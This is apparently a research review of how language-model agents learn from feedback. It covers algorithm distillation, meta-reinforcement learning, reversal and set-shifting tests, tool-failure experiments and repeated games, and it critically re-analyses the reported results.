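Training can also teach a model how to improve through trial and error. Laskin and colleagues introduced one such method, algorithm distillation, in 2022. It trains a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next action in the full training histories of a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because each history progresses from clumsy attempts to skilled ones, the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict actions across many episodes. After training, it can improve at a new task as its own history grows, without any change to its weights.

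Lee and colleagues took a more direct route in 2023 with the decision-pretrained transformer. During training, the model reads a record D of actions and rewards from one task, followed by a situation s, and has to predict the best action a* there. Training minimises

−log p(a* | D, s)

averaged over many tasks. The trainer has to know the best action in each training task, but the model needs only the record when it meets a new one.

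This objective can produce exploration without a bonus for exploring. Suppose the training tasks are bandits with two arms, A and B, whose payoff rates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Among the tasks where A failed once and B succeeded once, A is the better arm in one sixth. The most accurate prediction therefore gives A a one-sixth probability of being better, and a model that samples from its predictions will try A that often. This is Thompson sampling, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that later theory confirms pretrained transformers can implement it.

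Such a model acquires its ability to learn from feedback through training, so that ability depends on the training tasks. If A had been better in nearly all of them, the model would rightly keep choosing A after many failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe such training as laborious, expensive and possibly specific to one type of task.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked inside a model trained this way. The model was a small three-layer transformer, trained from scratch on mazes where each position appeared as a string of random numbers. They gave it a record of another agent's exploration of a new maze. On a 5-by-5 grid, the model could navigate to the reward almost perfectly when the record included one visit to it. Conventional algorithms trained on the same record did worse.

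The model also took shortcuts through positions absent from the record in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. It could do this because every training grid had the same layout, and only the reward's location and the numbers for each position changed. The model had learned the layout in its weights and used the context to find the reward.

Fang and Rajan found that the transformer did part of the calculation while it read the record, stored the intermediate results in its internal representation of each recorded step, and retrieved them when it had to act. This method differs from the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, which either store a value for each action or simulate possible paths before acting. The record came from a separate exploring policy, so the experiment explains how a model can use experience but not how it decides to gather more. A language model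 trained on text may also work differently.

### Rewarding what happens on the next attempt

Standard reinforcement learning gives a language agent little reason to explore, because it rewards each attempt separately. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way with one common algorithm solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt and 51.6% within three attempts. The two extra attempts solved only about 5% of the boards it had failed at first.

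Their remedy is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks with several attempts at each, so that it learns how to learn within a task. The agent keeps its earlier attempts in its context, and an action earns credit for later successes as well as immediate ones:

G(n) = g(n) + γ g(n+1) + γ² g(n+2) + …

Here g(n) is the reward from attempt n and γ, set to 0.6, is the weight on each following attempt.

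In an invented example, agents get a second attempt only if the first fails. A cautious agent has a 0.3 chance of success on each attempt. An exploring agent has only a 0.2 chance on the first, but what it finds raises its chance on the second to 0.6. Training on single attempts favours the cautious agent, by 0.3 to 0.2. Training on both attempts, with success on the second discounted by γ = 0.6, favours the exploring agent, which scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49 against the cautious agent's 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43.

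The new method raised success rates by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop, compared with standard reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts. The agent also wrote a reflection after each failure, and the training rewarded reflections that led to success on the next attempt, so the gains can't be attributed to exploration alone. *MAGE* (2026) applies a similar method to games against a pool of opponents.

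In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, with three attempts at each task and a reward for every success. Improvement on these games might come from learning the games themselves better, so the team tested the model on two different ones. These were a maze, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it has to work out a hidden sequence in three guesses per attempt.

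| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maze solved on third attempt | Mastermind solved on third attempt | New states visited on second attempt after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22% | 27% | 1.64 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% | 4.11 |
| Reinforcement learning across three attempts | 55% | 59% | 4.69 |

With 256 tasks per game, the difference between the two kinds of training is about two standard errors in the maze and more than nine in Mastermind. The Mastermind result is particularly good evidence of learning from feedback, because no habit from training could reveal the hidden sequence. The sequence stays the same across attempts, so some of the third-attempt successes are probably agents repeating a sequence they had already found, but they still had to find it first.

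The last column gives less support to the idea that the new training works mainly by increasing exploration, because training on single attempts had already produced most of the rise in new states. The agent trained across attempts explored slightly more and seems to have made much better use of what it found.

It is harder to judge how far the skill transfers. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets structured clues about each guess. But familiarity with that kind of puzzle can't have been enough, because the model trained on single attempts had also practised Wordle and did worse at Mastermind than the original model. The advantage was smaller in the maze, which is less like the training games.

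Lin and colleagues also report that a 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model, on these two games. The comparison favours their model because, unlike GPT-5.2, it had special practice on related games. For the tests of model size, they also chose the training checkpoint with the highest third-attempt success on the test games, while GPT-5.2 had no such selection.

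Still, larger models gained more from this training, mostly on the second and third attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse on its first attempt, as one would expect if it was using that attempt to gather information. In all of these games, though, whatever the agent discovers stays true until the task ends, so the training gives it no practice at noticing when an action stops earning reward.

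## What do agents do when the rewarded action changes?

An agent can learn which action is rewarded and then fail to notice when that changes. Psychologists have two standard tests for this. In reversal learning, one of two options is rewarded more often until the experimenter swaps their reward rates without warning. In set-shifting, people must work out a rule, such as sorting cards by colour, and the rule then changes, also without warning.

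Researchers describe the results with three measures. Win-stay is the share of rewarded choices that the agent repeats on its next turn. Lose-shift is the share of unrewarded choices after which it switches. Perseveration is continuing to choose an action after it stops being the rewarded one. Strictly, this requires the agent to have settled on that action while it was rewarded. An agent that never found the rewarded action may repeat an unrewarded one just as persistently, but this isn't perseveration in the strict sense.

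### How many losses should it take?

Suppose the good option wins 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and an agent is 95% sure that it has the good one. The odds are 19 to 1. A loss is four times as likely from the bad option as from the good one, so each loss divides the odds by four:

odds after n losses = 19 / 4ⁿ

After one loss, the agent is 83% sure that its current action is still the rewarded one. After two losses it is 54% sure, and after three it is 23% sure. It should therefore stay after the first two losses and switch after the third. A win multiplies the odds by four, which cancels one loss.

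This calculation assumes that the payoffs don't change. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance they swap before each choice. After one loss, the agent's confidence in its current option falls to 83%, and the possibility of a swap lowers it to 76% by the next choice. A second loss brings it down to 44%, so the agent should now switch after two losses. If the right option always wins, the agent should switch after one loss. A lose-shift rate therefore means little unless we know how noisy the feedback is and how often the payoffs change.

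### Two planets and three hidden states

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model played a space explorer who chose between planets E and V and won or lost 100 coins each time. In one hidden state, choosing E won 80% of the time and choosing V won 20%. A second state reversed these rates, and in a third both planets won half the time. The state changed once the model had picked a target planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 choices at the latest. The target was the better planet or, when the odds were equal, the one that had been worse before.

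On the fixed schedule, the states always came in the same order: E better, both even, V better, then straight back to E better. On the random schedule, the next state was either of the other two, chosen at random. Each model played 200 runs of 250 choices on each schedule. It was given its whole history and told in the prompt that feedback was noisy and that the better planet might change several times.

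| Player (fixed / random schedule) | Lose-shift | Perseveration, in choices | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.24 / 0.21 | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 0.50 | 2.9 | 137 |

The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. It had the same three states, rule for changing them and number of choices, but people chose between two shapes and earned small cash bonuses. Its analysis excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 55%. If the comparison also excludes those people, it favours humans, because nobody removed the models' bad runs.

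All three models repeated more than 93% of their winning choices, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models underreact to losses. That seems right for DeepSeek, which hardly ever switched after a loss. The evidence against the other two is weaker than their lose-shift rates (the share of losses followed by a switch) suggest. An agent that chose by coin toss would score 0.5 without responding to losses at all. An agent that lost 110 times and switched exactly once after each of 20 changes of state would score only 0.18.

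Perseveration, or continuing to choose the old planet after a reversal, is better evidence that Gemini and GPT-5.2 were slow to adapt. The old planet then loses 80% of the time, so losses outnumber wins by two or three after about three to five choices. Both models took about seven choices to switch on the fixed schedule, even though every second reversal followed a state with even odds, which should already have weakened their preference for the old planet.

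### What the fitted learning rates mean

To find out why the models differed, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to their choices. Each planet has a value Q that starts at 0. After a win (r = 1) or a loss (r = −1), the chosen planet's value changes to

Q + η (r − Q)

where η is the learning rate. The rule has one rate for wins and another for losses. On the random schedule, the fitted rates for losses were 0.03 for DeepSeek, 0.11 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Gemini, and the human rate was 0.76. If a planet's value stands at 0.8, it takes DeepSeek 20 losses in a row to bring it below zero. GPT-5.2 needs five, Gemini two and people one.

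Gemini's rate for losses was about the same as its rate for wins, so indifference to losses can't explain why it didn't switch. Another parameter in the fitted rule determines how consistently the agent chooses the planet with the higher value. When one planet's value is 0.2 higher, the rule fitted to Gemini picks that planet 84% of the time, compared with 57% for the rule fitted to humans.

These explanations depend on the choice of learning rule. When Wang and colleagues used a rule in which each result also moves the other planet's value in the opposite direction, Gemini's learning rate for losses fell to 0.15 and its rate for wins rose to 0.38, so the two were no longer equal. The human rates are also unreliable. When people repeated the reversal task after five weeks, Schaaf and colleagues found almost no correlation between their learning rates for wins in the two sessions (0.12 at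 most), though the rates for losses were more stable. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as literal measurements.

### Checking the scores

Gemini's 136 wins on the random schedule nearly match the human 137, but the range between chance and perfect choices is narrow. Choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances add up to 100% in every state, while always choosing the better planet would win about 175 times. People and Gemini both scored much closer to the coin-toss average, and GPT-5.2 scored below it on the fixed schedule.

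A player that used only the last result, staying after a win and switching after a loss, would have beaten them all, with about 148 wins over the whole game. In an 80/20 state, this player has an 80% chance of choosing the better planet next, whichever planet it is on now, because it stays on the better planet 80% of the time and leaves the worse one 80% of the time. Switching after every loss is too hasty when the agent is confident and the world is stable, but it does little harm when no state lasts more than 16 choices.

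DeepSeek's 84 wins on the fixed schedule are hard to explain. Extreme persistence alone wouldn't produce so few, because a player that picked the same planet every time would win roughly 100 to 115 under the published rules. To win only 84, DeepSeek must have picked the worse planet far more than half the time. Its 118 wins on the random schedule do fit a player that rarely switches planets.

The perseveration figures also need a correction. The published formula counts every choice of the old planet from the change of state until the agent first chooses a different one, even if the state ends first. An agent that keeps choosing the same planet through several states therefore gets one very long count, which is how DeepSeek can average 27.4 choices even though a state ends after 16.

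On the random schedule, the formula also counts some correct choices as perseveration. After a state in which E is better, the even state follows half the time, and half of those even states lead back to E. The old planet is therefore correct again in a quarter of the scored states. This may explain why random changes made all three models more persistent but also reduced their losses after a change. Wang and colleagues found this result puzzling and suggest that the models commit more strongly when the world is unpredictable. The correct choices would account for Gemini's whole increase from 7.2 to 10.1 if its counts in those states averaged about 18, which is plausible for an agent that keeps choosing the same planet throughout a correct state and for some choices afterwards.

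The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, a format in which models weigh evidence poorly. They adapted slowly under these conditions, but the results could be quite different if they reasoned in writing before answering.

### Cards and nonsense words

Earlier tests had already found models that kept using an old rule after it changed. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models, mostly from 2024, a text version of the Wisconsin card sorting test. The model matched each card to one of four others by shape, colour or number, and the rule changed every 12 turns. Average accuracy was 80% when the rule was shape, 44% for colour and 26% for number, which is about chance. When the rule returned to shape, accuracy rose to 76%. The researchers call this a "shape sink". Shape was always the first rule, though, so the models may have preferred it because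 of their training or may have kept using the first rule that worked. Starting half of the runs with another rule would distinguish between these explanations.

In the same benchmark's reversal task, the lowest-scoring models kept choosing the same option after the payoffs swapped, while most others stayed after wins and switched after losses. That strategy failed in a harder task, where the reward moved to the other option every two turns and none of the models learned to anticipate the change. An agent using it loses the first turn after each move and wins the second, so it gets half the rewards.

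A different version of the card test gave nearly the opposite result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, told five models that the rule could change, and changed it only after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all beat 120 human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. The four models that beat the humans made more perseverative errors than random ones, as a near-perfect player would. The first card after a change is always a perseverative error, because the player can't know that the rule has changed. The player then has two rules left to choose from and guesses wrong half the time, so each change leads to an average of one perseverative error and half a random one.

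Neither version shows whether a model has understood the change or merely stops doing whatever failed last. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used four made-up words, each with a correct answer of "left" or "right". At a reversal, the correct answer flipped for all four words at once. A player who understands this can change its answer for "teq" after a single mistake on "baf". Repeating the answer that had previously been correct for "teq" would now be wrong.

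Some sessions showed this. On the turn after the first error, accuracy was over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Zeng and Wang had selected those sessions because accuracy on that turn was above chance, which partly explains the high figures. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were clearly rarer in models than in people, and more common in larger open models than in smaller ones.

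Training can also strengthen the tendency to repeat. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had it make its own choices in a task where an 80/20 payoff reversed after 50 turns. The large version of Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept the same option to the end. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama reversed more clearly, although it was worse at predicting the choices of a simulated learner. Someone who switches ten times in 100 turns repeats the previous choice on 89 of the 99 turns after the first, so a model can predict most choices by always predicting a repeat, but a model that makes its own choices this way keeps the same option after the payoff reverses.

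### Tools that silently stop working

Real agents are more likely to encounter a broken tool than a bandit task whose rewards reverse. Ye gave scheduling agents three groups of lookup tools, all described as able to find a free meeting slot. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure with no explanation. The working group never failed, so one failure was enough to show that a group was broken, whereas even the better planet sometimes produced a loss.

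Each session had 90 turns. Tool group A worked for the first 15 turns, then group B worked instead. After turn 40, the session split into three branches: A worked again in one, C worked for the first time in another, and B kept working in the third. The table shows how often agents called none of the working tools in the 25 turns after the split, over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B still works (no change) | A works again | C works for the first time |
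|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

The control in the first column matters most for Gemini, which missed the working tools in a fifth of turns even when nothing had changed. The shift to C raised that rate by 38 percentage points. MiMo had no trouble when A came back, probably because it had never stopped calling A.

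Ye also measured how often an agent called the same set of groups on every turn after a change. This happened in 66% of windows for MiMo and Gemini, 50% for DeepSeek and 9% for GPT-5.5. The measure is meant to capture rigidity, but it includes the branches without a change, where sticking to one routine is correct. An agent can also repeat a routine and still get its work done if the routine includes a working tool alongside a broken one.

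DeepSeek and Gemini did perseverate in the strict sense. In most of their runs, at least 80% of lookup calls went to B just before the change. When these runs then missed C, they went back to B in 100% of cases for DeepSeek and 93% for Gemini. Only two of MiMo's 16 runs had settled on B, so most of its failures came from never finding a single reliable group.

In one log, DeepSeek chose group A at the start and kept calling it after it had stopped working, through both later changes. On the turn when group C became the working group, two A tools failed. DeepSeek noted "All failed", took a time from a time-zone tool that also listed free slots, and drafted the email. The verifier counted the turn as a failure, but the failed calls gave DeepSeek little reason to look for a working lookup tool because it had another source for the answer.

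Making the error message clearer, by stating that the failed tools were temporarily unavailable, barely changed DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's scores, though Ye tried this in only four runs with DeepSeek and five with GPT-5.5. The wording of the error had made equally little difference to the small models that copied their failed calls.

### Rigid or just careful?

GPT-5.5 completed the task in 87% of turns after the shift to C, the best of the four models, but it had one of the lowest scores for set-shifting accuracy. That score is the product of the shares of lookup calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls the right group and one other gets 0.5 in each window, and so 0.25 after two changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 when A came back and 0.28 when B kept working. Its low score therefore reflects a standing habit of making extra calls and is almost no evidence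 of how it handles a change.

The agent reacted to the harder change, calling all three groups in 51% of turns after C took over, compared with 16% when nothing had changed. This looks like a search in response to failures. But the agent still missed C in 13% of turns, so it was not always calling every group.

Ye suggests that the extra calls come from lingering uncertainty, and notes that redundant calls can protect against unreliable results. They weren't a very good hedge here, because an agent could call whatever worked last and try another group in the same turn if it failed. That agent would make at most eight failed calls in 90 turns, two at the start and two at each change, while an agent that called one unnecessary group on every turn would make 90 unnecessary calls. Nothing in the test discouraged extra calls, though, apart from an instruction in the standard prompt to be "targeted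 and efficient".

The order of the calls would help show whether GPT-5.5 is repeating a habit or hedging. If, turn after turn, it calls a tool that doesn't work, sees the failure and then calls the working one, it is repeating a habit and recovering from it. If it sends both calls together, it is hedging. Penalising each call would be another test, because an agent that is hedging should make fewer extra calls as the penalty increases.

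The stronger models behaved very differently when Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups in one turn.

| Model | Set-shifting accuracy, standard prompt | With the instruction | Turns that missed a newly working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
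| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

Part of GPT-5.5's jump is automatic, because an agent that stops mixing groups no longer dilutes its score. This doesn't explain the results in the last column. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently treat a failure as a signal to look elsewhere, but didn't reliably do so by default. The same advice in the prompt made little difference for MiMo and Gemini. Each model had only eight runs with the instruction, so these small changes may be noise.

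How many tools the agent tried also depended heavily on what it expected from their descriptions, before it saw any outcome. In another set of tasks with five groups of storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when they presented them as competing providers. In both cases, only one group worked.

Ye ran Claude Opus 4.8 only six times because of the cost. The model missed the newly working group in 1% of turns, but sent only about a third of its lookup calls there. When A came back, the model sent 97% of its calls to A.

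### When nothing takes the reward's place

In all of these tests, the reward moves from one action to another. An agent can then fail because it persists with the old action or because it can't find the new one. Removing the reward entirely would be a cleaner test of whether agents abandon the old action, but few such tests of language-model agents exist.

The closest study is *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), in which agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters queried a knowledge base that had stopped returning anything useful. When asked, the agents recognised that the results were useless, but they rarely stopped querying. Giving them a rule for when to stop didn't help, except that Llama-3.1-8B partly followed it. The bandit experiments showed a similar gap between correct calculations and greedy choices. The study is only weak evidence that the habit is harmful, however, because queries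 carried no penalty and an agent that kept going until a known deadline was no less successful. A harness that counted the useless results and ended the search itself did stop the querying.

Research on habits in animals offers a stricter design. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulates it with a small trained agent that isn't a language model. Pressing a lever has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and resting always gives 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever permanently stops giving rewards, and in one version the reward for resting stays the same. The experiment tests whether longer training makes the agent keep pressing for longer after the change.

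With a frozen language model, an experimenter could write the training phase into the context and vary its length. A learner that allows for rewards stopping should give up quickly, and the length of the training phase should make almost no difference. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the lever still works. An unrewarded press is twice as likely if the lever has stopped working, so each one halves the odds that it still works, and after nine in a row resting becomes the better choice. A learner that only averages its results, like the invoice agent with its Beta belief, would need about 400 unrewarded presses after 100 recorded presses, and about 8,000 after 2,000. An agent that copies the actions in its record should also press for longer after a longer history, but it would do so even if the experimenter deleted the rewards from the record.

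## Do agents change strategy when payoffs or opponents change?

In the reversal tests, an agent had to discover a change from its results. In experiments with games, the prompt usually states the payoffs, so an agent can respond to new payoffs before its first move. This takes reading and reasoning, but no learning from feedback. The agent does have to use the record of earlier moves to learn how the other player behaves.

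### Which changes should matter

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one player's points in a version with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0.

| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes none of these comparisons, so theory predicts that an agent will behave the same way before and after. If it does, the result doesn't show whether it used the payoffs or followed a habit.

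Lowering the 10 to 5 makes cooperation the best reply to cooperation, because 6 now beats 5, but defecting is still the best reply to defection. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 6q on average and defecting earns 5q + 2(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above two thirds. An agent that knows the other player will cooperate should switch to cooperating, and one that keeps defecting is probably following a default strategy. An agent without that knowledge may keep defecting because it expects the other player to defect.

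The main studies below give the payoffs in the prompt, so they mostly test how agents respond to stated incentives. An experimenter could test whether agents learn from the payoffs they receive by leaving the payoff table out of the prompt and reporting only the points after each round.

### Multiplying the payoffs

Models react to the size of the payoffs, although theory predicts that multiplying them all by the same number should have no effect. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 in ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. The smallest payoffs generally led to the most defection. In the round-by-round choices, this pattern was clear for GPT-4o, weak for Claude 3.5 Haiku and reversed for Mistral Large. The paper plots total penalties for this game but doesn't tabulate cooperation rates.

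*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is a later, much larger test by several of the same researchers. It used ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and five newer models. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. The prompt also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was with the cooperative instruction than with the selfish one.

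| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate across scales | Effect of instruction, scales up to 0.1 | Effect of instruction, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

The variation across scales is unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the scale labels rarely produced ranges this large for any model. The biggest changes came at small scales, and their direction differed between models. Grok mostly defected when payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew.

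The negative numbers in the table suggest that some models misread the game. Both studies used penalties as payoffs, so 0 was the best result. Option A was defection, with a penalty of 6 if both players chose it and 0 for a player who chose it alone. Option B was cooperation, with a penalty of 2 if both chose it and 10 for a player who chose it alone. A model that mistook these penalties for rewards would see B as the selfish choice, because B would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chose B. It would then choose B when told to be selfish, and the researchers would count that as cooperation.

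Han and colleagues don't establish why the instructions had the opposite effect, but there are other signs of confusion. Their Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. In the earlier study, Huynh and colleagues thought Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. The models clearly responded to the numbers, but some changes in "cooperation" may be changes in how often the models misunderstood those numbers.

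### Changing the real incentives

Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game, in which each of three players keeps 10 points or puts them into a common pool. The harness multiplies the pool by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and splits it equally. Players who contribute get back 3.67, 6.67 or 9.67 points from their own 10, so keeping the points always earns more, but the loss from contributing falls from 6.33 points to 0.33 as the multiplier rises. All three models contributed more at higher multipliers for most of the game. This is a sensible response to the stated incentives, though each average comes from only six to ten runs.

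Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, give a more exact prediction to test. Their models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The prompt said how similar the other agent's decision-making was, from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model treats this figure, s, as the chance that the other agent will cooperate if it does, and otherwise expects defection. If mutual cooperation pays R and cooperating alone pays 0, then cooperating earns sR on average and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better when

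s > 1/R

which is 50% in the original game. The researchers then increased what each player gains from the other's cooperation. This raised R to 5 and then to about 10, and lowered the predicted threshold to 20% and about 10%.

In the original game, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B switched to full cooperation once similarity reached 60% to 80%. With the larger benefits, they cooperated almost every time once it reached 10% to 30%. Even with only ten samples per condition, a fixed level of cooperation can't explain this pattern. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no clear effect. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, whose largest effects came from small fractions that Kundu and colleagues didn't test.

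GPT-5.4 mini defected in every version. Defecting always gives a higher payoff if the other agent's choice is independent, so this isn't evidence of a default strategy. But the cooperating models didn't always judge whether the similarity score was relevant. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it even when the prompt said it came from random coin tosses or die rolls.

Kundu and colleagues also tested the Stag Hunt, the type of game that results from lowering the 10 to 5. Without any similarity score, the newer models defected almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often cooperated in the Stag Hunt, a switch that a general habit of defecting would not produce. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that GPT-4 defected less as cooperation became more rewarding, and that it followed the game's structure better than GPT-3.5 did.

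Models can still differ greatly in their default behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Google models cooperated as long as the other player could punish them, then always defected. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, where a player interested only in points would defect.

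In games of pure conflict, an agent must consider its opponent's payoffs as well as its own. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other gains nothing by favouring either option. A larger prize for one player should therefore change how often the opponent picks each option, but not how often that player does. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models instead responded to their own prize and made almost predictable choices. After relatively few observations, an opponent could exploit this to earn more than its equilibrium payoff.

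### Adapting to the other player's moves

An agent that reacts to its opponent may only be copying. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, repeats the opponent's last move, so a model that copies recent text could appear to play it. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. At least one of the models cooperated more once that probability rose clearly above one half, though it would have earned more by defecting, because the opponents' moves didn't depend on its own.

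The Battle of the Sexes game distinguishes copying from anticipation more clearly. Two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If the partner alternates between the options, an agent that copies the partner's last move never matches the current one, and an agent that always picks its own favourite matches half the time. An agent has to anticipate each switch to match every time.

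In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 failed to coordinate over ten rounds with a partner that alternated its moves. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. GPT-4 could evidently follow the pattern but didn't use it by default, at least when it had to answer with a single token.

In the same study, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player who had defected once. This is weaker evidence of rigidity, because GPT-4 had been told how many rounds there were and defecting earned it the most points. When told that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round.

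Later models varied in how well they coordinated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the first round of the Battle of the Sexes and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o and its partner started with opposite choices and reached moderate coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. GPT-4o's improvement suggests that it adapted, but its partner was also a language model, so either player or both could have changed.

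Newer models can also produce strategies that react to an opponent. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 99% of the time with other cooperative strategies and 30% with aggressive ones. But as the bandit experiments showed, a model that can produce a good strategy may not follow it turn by turn.

In Han and colleagues' games, an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. The analysis seems to combine games with different instructions, so this pattern may not be evidence of copying or habit. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, an agent's last move would predict its next one perfectly, even if no agent looked at the record of past moves.

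### Two bots that need opposite replies

A fixed habit can look like successful adaptation when the opponent happens to suit it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots. The "switching" bot repeats its move after a win and copies its opponent's last move after a loss. The "staying" bot repeats its move after a loss and copies its opponent's last move after a win.

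| Player's next move | Switching bot plays paper | Staying bot plays rock |
|---|---|---|
| Paper again | Draw | Win |
| Scissors | Win | Loss |
| Rock | Loss | Draw |

On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost against the switching bot, compared with 2.0 for people. Against the staying bot, which a player can beat just by repeating a winning move, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, but the models lost 6.4 more than they won. The models may have kept expecting a loser to change its move, which helps against the switching bot but hurts against the staying bot.

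DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost to the staying bot by about 20 rounds, so reasoning didn't guarantee adaptation. Only Claude 3.7 finished ahead of both bots, by 6.0 and 0.7 rounds. The averages appear to come from about three matches per model and bot, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Knowing the opponent and acting on it

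An agent that plays badly against a predictable opponent may have the wrong belief about the opponent, or it may have the right belief and not act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tries to separate these causes in repeated two-action games where the opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability. It estimates the model's belief about that probability with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

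Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Playing the best reply to the belief that a probe decoded from its internal activity would have gained nearly all of the rest. The probe may have computed part of that belief itself rather than reading it from the model, since a similar formula applied directly to the record of moves did almost as well. But the models would also have earned more by playing the best reply to the beliefs they stated in words, a comparison that doesn't depend on the probe.

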